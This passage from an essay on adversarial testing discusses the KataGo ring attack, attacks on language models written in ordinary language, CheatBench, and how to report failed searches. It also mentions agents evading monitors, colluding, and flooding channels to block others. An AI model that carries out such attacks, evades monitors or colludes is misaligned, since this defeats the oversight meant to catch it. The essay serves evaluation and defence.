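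Another experiment used a six-card version of poker, a game small enough that one can calculate exactly how much a best responder could gain. PSRO did better than a rival training method against a fixed set of computer opponents, but the rival method eventually left a best responder less to gain. A tester who used only the fixed opponents would have preferred PSRO, even though the rival method eventually did better in the worst case.

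In larger games, the trained opponent may not be the best possible one, so its winnings are only a lower bound on what a best responder could gain.

The search is also limited to moves that the simulator and the trained opponent can produce. A search in the AI Economist could discover clever uses of the workers' fifty actions, but not emigration. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains an attacking and a defending language model against each other, gives a milder example. It reports that for one model, training cut the success rate of an attack written in ordinary language from 45% to 7%. For an attack that adds strings of odd-looking text, unlike the readable prompts the defence mainly targeted, the rate fell from 62% to 25%.

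### A Go program that had mostly played itself

In the board game Go, the simulator can represent every legal move, so any missing strategy is one the search failed to find. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and became much better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponents could check how a copy of KataGo would play in any position but had no access to its internal workings. The first opponent got KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

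Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from ending games early, and the first opponent lost all 1,000 of its next games. But when they repeated the search, they found a second weakness. The new opponent lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, even though the new opponent is bad enough at Go that human amateurs can beat it.

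In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own practice of starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The second trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and the third replaced its network with a vision transformer. The table combines results from both teams. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by Tseng's organisation, FAR.AI.

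| Version of KataGo | Positions KataGo examines per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, some practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
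| After nine rounds, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against a new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks KataGo had already faced. The original ring attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version; the 47% in the table comes from an attacker trained further against defended networks. The defences also made new attacks harder. The new attacker in the second-last row almost always lost once KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. But we can't read the whole table as a trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training.

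Failed searches made some versions look safer than they were. In the nine-round experiment, three of the attackers did relatively poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, but the final attacker beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues think the three earlier attackers had got stuck on poor strategies.

They suspect that self-play caused the weakness, because playing an opponent with the same strengths and habits does little to make a program explore. Both teams suggest that methods such as PSRO might do better, but neither tested this on Go.

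More recent evidence doesn't settle whether KataGo is still vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining two designs cut the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24%, but the test used 24 existing games, not a newly trained attacker. KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers in August 2026. The ratings on KataGo's training site don't measure resistance to attack. They come only from games between KataGo's own networks, which may inflate them slightly. We know of no attacker trained against the new networks.

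KataGo is still far stronger than people in ordinary play. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the world's best player got a two-stone head start and extra time to make a match against it roughly even. But a Go expert on Wang's team used the ring attack to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot online, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### Letting participants describe their own moves

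A tester can look for moves missing from the simulator by letting language-model agents write their own actions instead of choosing from a list. Current simulations leave little room for this. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) found that simulations of economic and strategic agents are heavily restricted, often to two agents with fixed ways of interacting. Their examples include Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment with fines.

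Free-form actions need a referee, either a person or another model, to decide what happens next. Suppose the firm in the filter example writes, "We run the dirty line at night." The simulation doesn't include time of day, so the referee has to estimate the chance that an inspector notices and fines the firm. With the costs used earlier, the firm cheats if that estimate is below 30% and complies if it is higher. So even when the firm finds a move that nobody listed, the result still depends on the referee's guess.

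Giving agents more freedom can also make it harder to tell what caused a result. Lee and colleagues give the example of agents that flood a communication channel to stop others from taking their turn. If cooperation then collapses, the cause may be the overloaded channel rather than the mechanism under test. Agents may also talk about cheating without doing it, as some did in the team tasks with private channels.

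Free-form runs are therefore better for discovering moves than for measuring their effects. Once working at night comes up in such a run, the tester can add it as an ordinary option, try several plausible detection rates, and run the test with and without that option.

### Paying outsiders to find failures

Outside testers may think of strategies that the designer and the designer's software miss. In the prompt-injection contest, for example, human participants beat scenarios that the automated search failed to beat. But the organiser has to pay for the prizes, give strangers access to the system and check their claims.

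An unclaimed prize is hard to interpret. Suppose a tester would need 20 hours, worth $2,000, to look for a flaw and expects a one-in-fifty chance of finding one. The search pays only if the prize is above $100,000. If the prize is $20,000 and nobody claims it, the mechanism may be sound, or testers may have decided that looking wasn't worth their time. A dishonest tester who could make $1 million by exploiting a flaw also has little reason to report it for $20,000. And a tester working alone may be unable to demonstrate collusion, so if prizes go to individuals, testers will tend to find evasion instead.

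KataGo shows that we can conclude little from the fact that nobody has noticed a weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did. Most of these people wanted to play or study Go, not to break KataGo. Once players knew about the ring attack, they found new variants of it, and KataGo's developers added some of these to its training.

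### Trying the mechanism in stages

In a field trial, nobody has to program the participants' options. The FCC's early auctions were like an unplanned field trial, and bidders found they could use the last three digits of their bids to signal to rivals. But participants in a trial can do real harm, and the tester can't easily run it again with one move removed.

A small pilot limits the harm, but it can also hide a loophole. Suppose it costs $50,000 to work out how to evade a rule, and evasion saves $100 per transaction. In a pilot with 200 transactions, evasion would save at most $20,000, so it wouldn't be worth attempting. The pilot could record no evasion even if it allowed every kind and recruited typical firms. With 100,000 transactions, evasion would save $10 million.

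Random audits can also miss evasion because of sampling error. If auditors check 300 random transactions and find no evasion, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (with 95% confidence), even if they catch every case in the transactions they check. A trial that relies on complaints instead of random audits may miss much more.

Adding new kinds of participants can also change the results. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between agents run by one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. They argue that new failures appear at each stage and that controls that are enough at the first stage aren't enough at the later ones. For example, a company that tests only its own agents won't see what happens when a supplier's agent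 has different interests.

Testers can avoid some of these restrictions by observing agents on an open platform instead of running a trial, but they have less control. Lee and colleagues discuss Moltbook, a social network where large numbers of AI agents post and vote. Its public records don't show how much the agents decided for themselves and how much their users directed them. If several agents there promoted the same product, they might be colluding, or one person might have instructed them all.

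### What to put in a test report

One successful exploit is enough to prove that a strategy exists, but a failed search doesn't rule it out. Failed searches are especially inconclusive with language models because, as Reid and colleagues explain, an agent's performance depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself, and small changes in a prompt's wording can affect it. An agent that fails to evade a monitor in one set-up might succeed with a better memory or a different prompt.

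A useful report should begin by listing the actions participants could and couldn't take. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents cheat, does this for its chess and Go tasks. Agents can play moves, reset the game, read files and send requests to other software, but they can't run shell commands, browse the web or delegate work to other agents.

The report should also give the reason for each exclusion. Leaving out bribery may be harmless if software also does the inspecting in real use, but readers should trust the result less if bribery was left out because nobody knew how to simulate it.

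Testers can also report how much effort they spent looking for other moves, including searches that found nothing. The KataGo studies compare the computation used for an attack with the amount used to train its target, which helps readers judge how thorough the search was. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), in which AI agents write attacks and defences for simulated robots, reports each agent's time limit of 40 or 60 minutes per session. For the walking robot, it also reports how the attacks did without any defence. Attacks that failed in those tests don't count towards the score, so the defence gets no credit for stopping them.

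Testers can search more widely if each search takes fewer resources. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require training an opponent before looking for situations in which a program plays badly.

Finally, the report should show how each added move changed the result. A full comparison is often impractical, because ten optional moves can appear in 1,024 combinations. A tester could instead add each move to the original test on its own, then remove each one from the full set, which takes 22 tests including the two starting points. For the tax example, this gives:

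| Option | Tax avoided when added to the original test | Tax avoided when removed from the full game |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 3.4 |
| Cash sales | 5 | 3 |
| Visits to the premises | 3 | 5 |
| Moving abroad | 3 | 3.4 |

Adding visits doesn't change the result of the original test, because visits only help against cash sales and the firm in that test can't make any. A report with only the first column would make visits look useless, like rotating inspectors in the filter example. Moving abroad makes no difference in either column, so the tester could leave it out of later tests as long as these payoffs stay the same.
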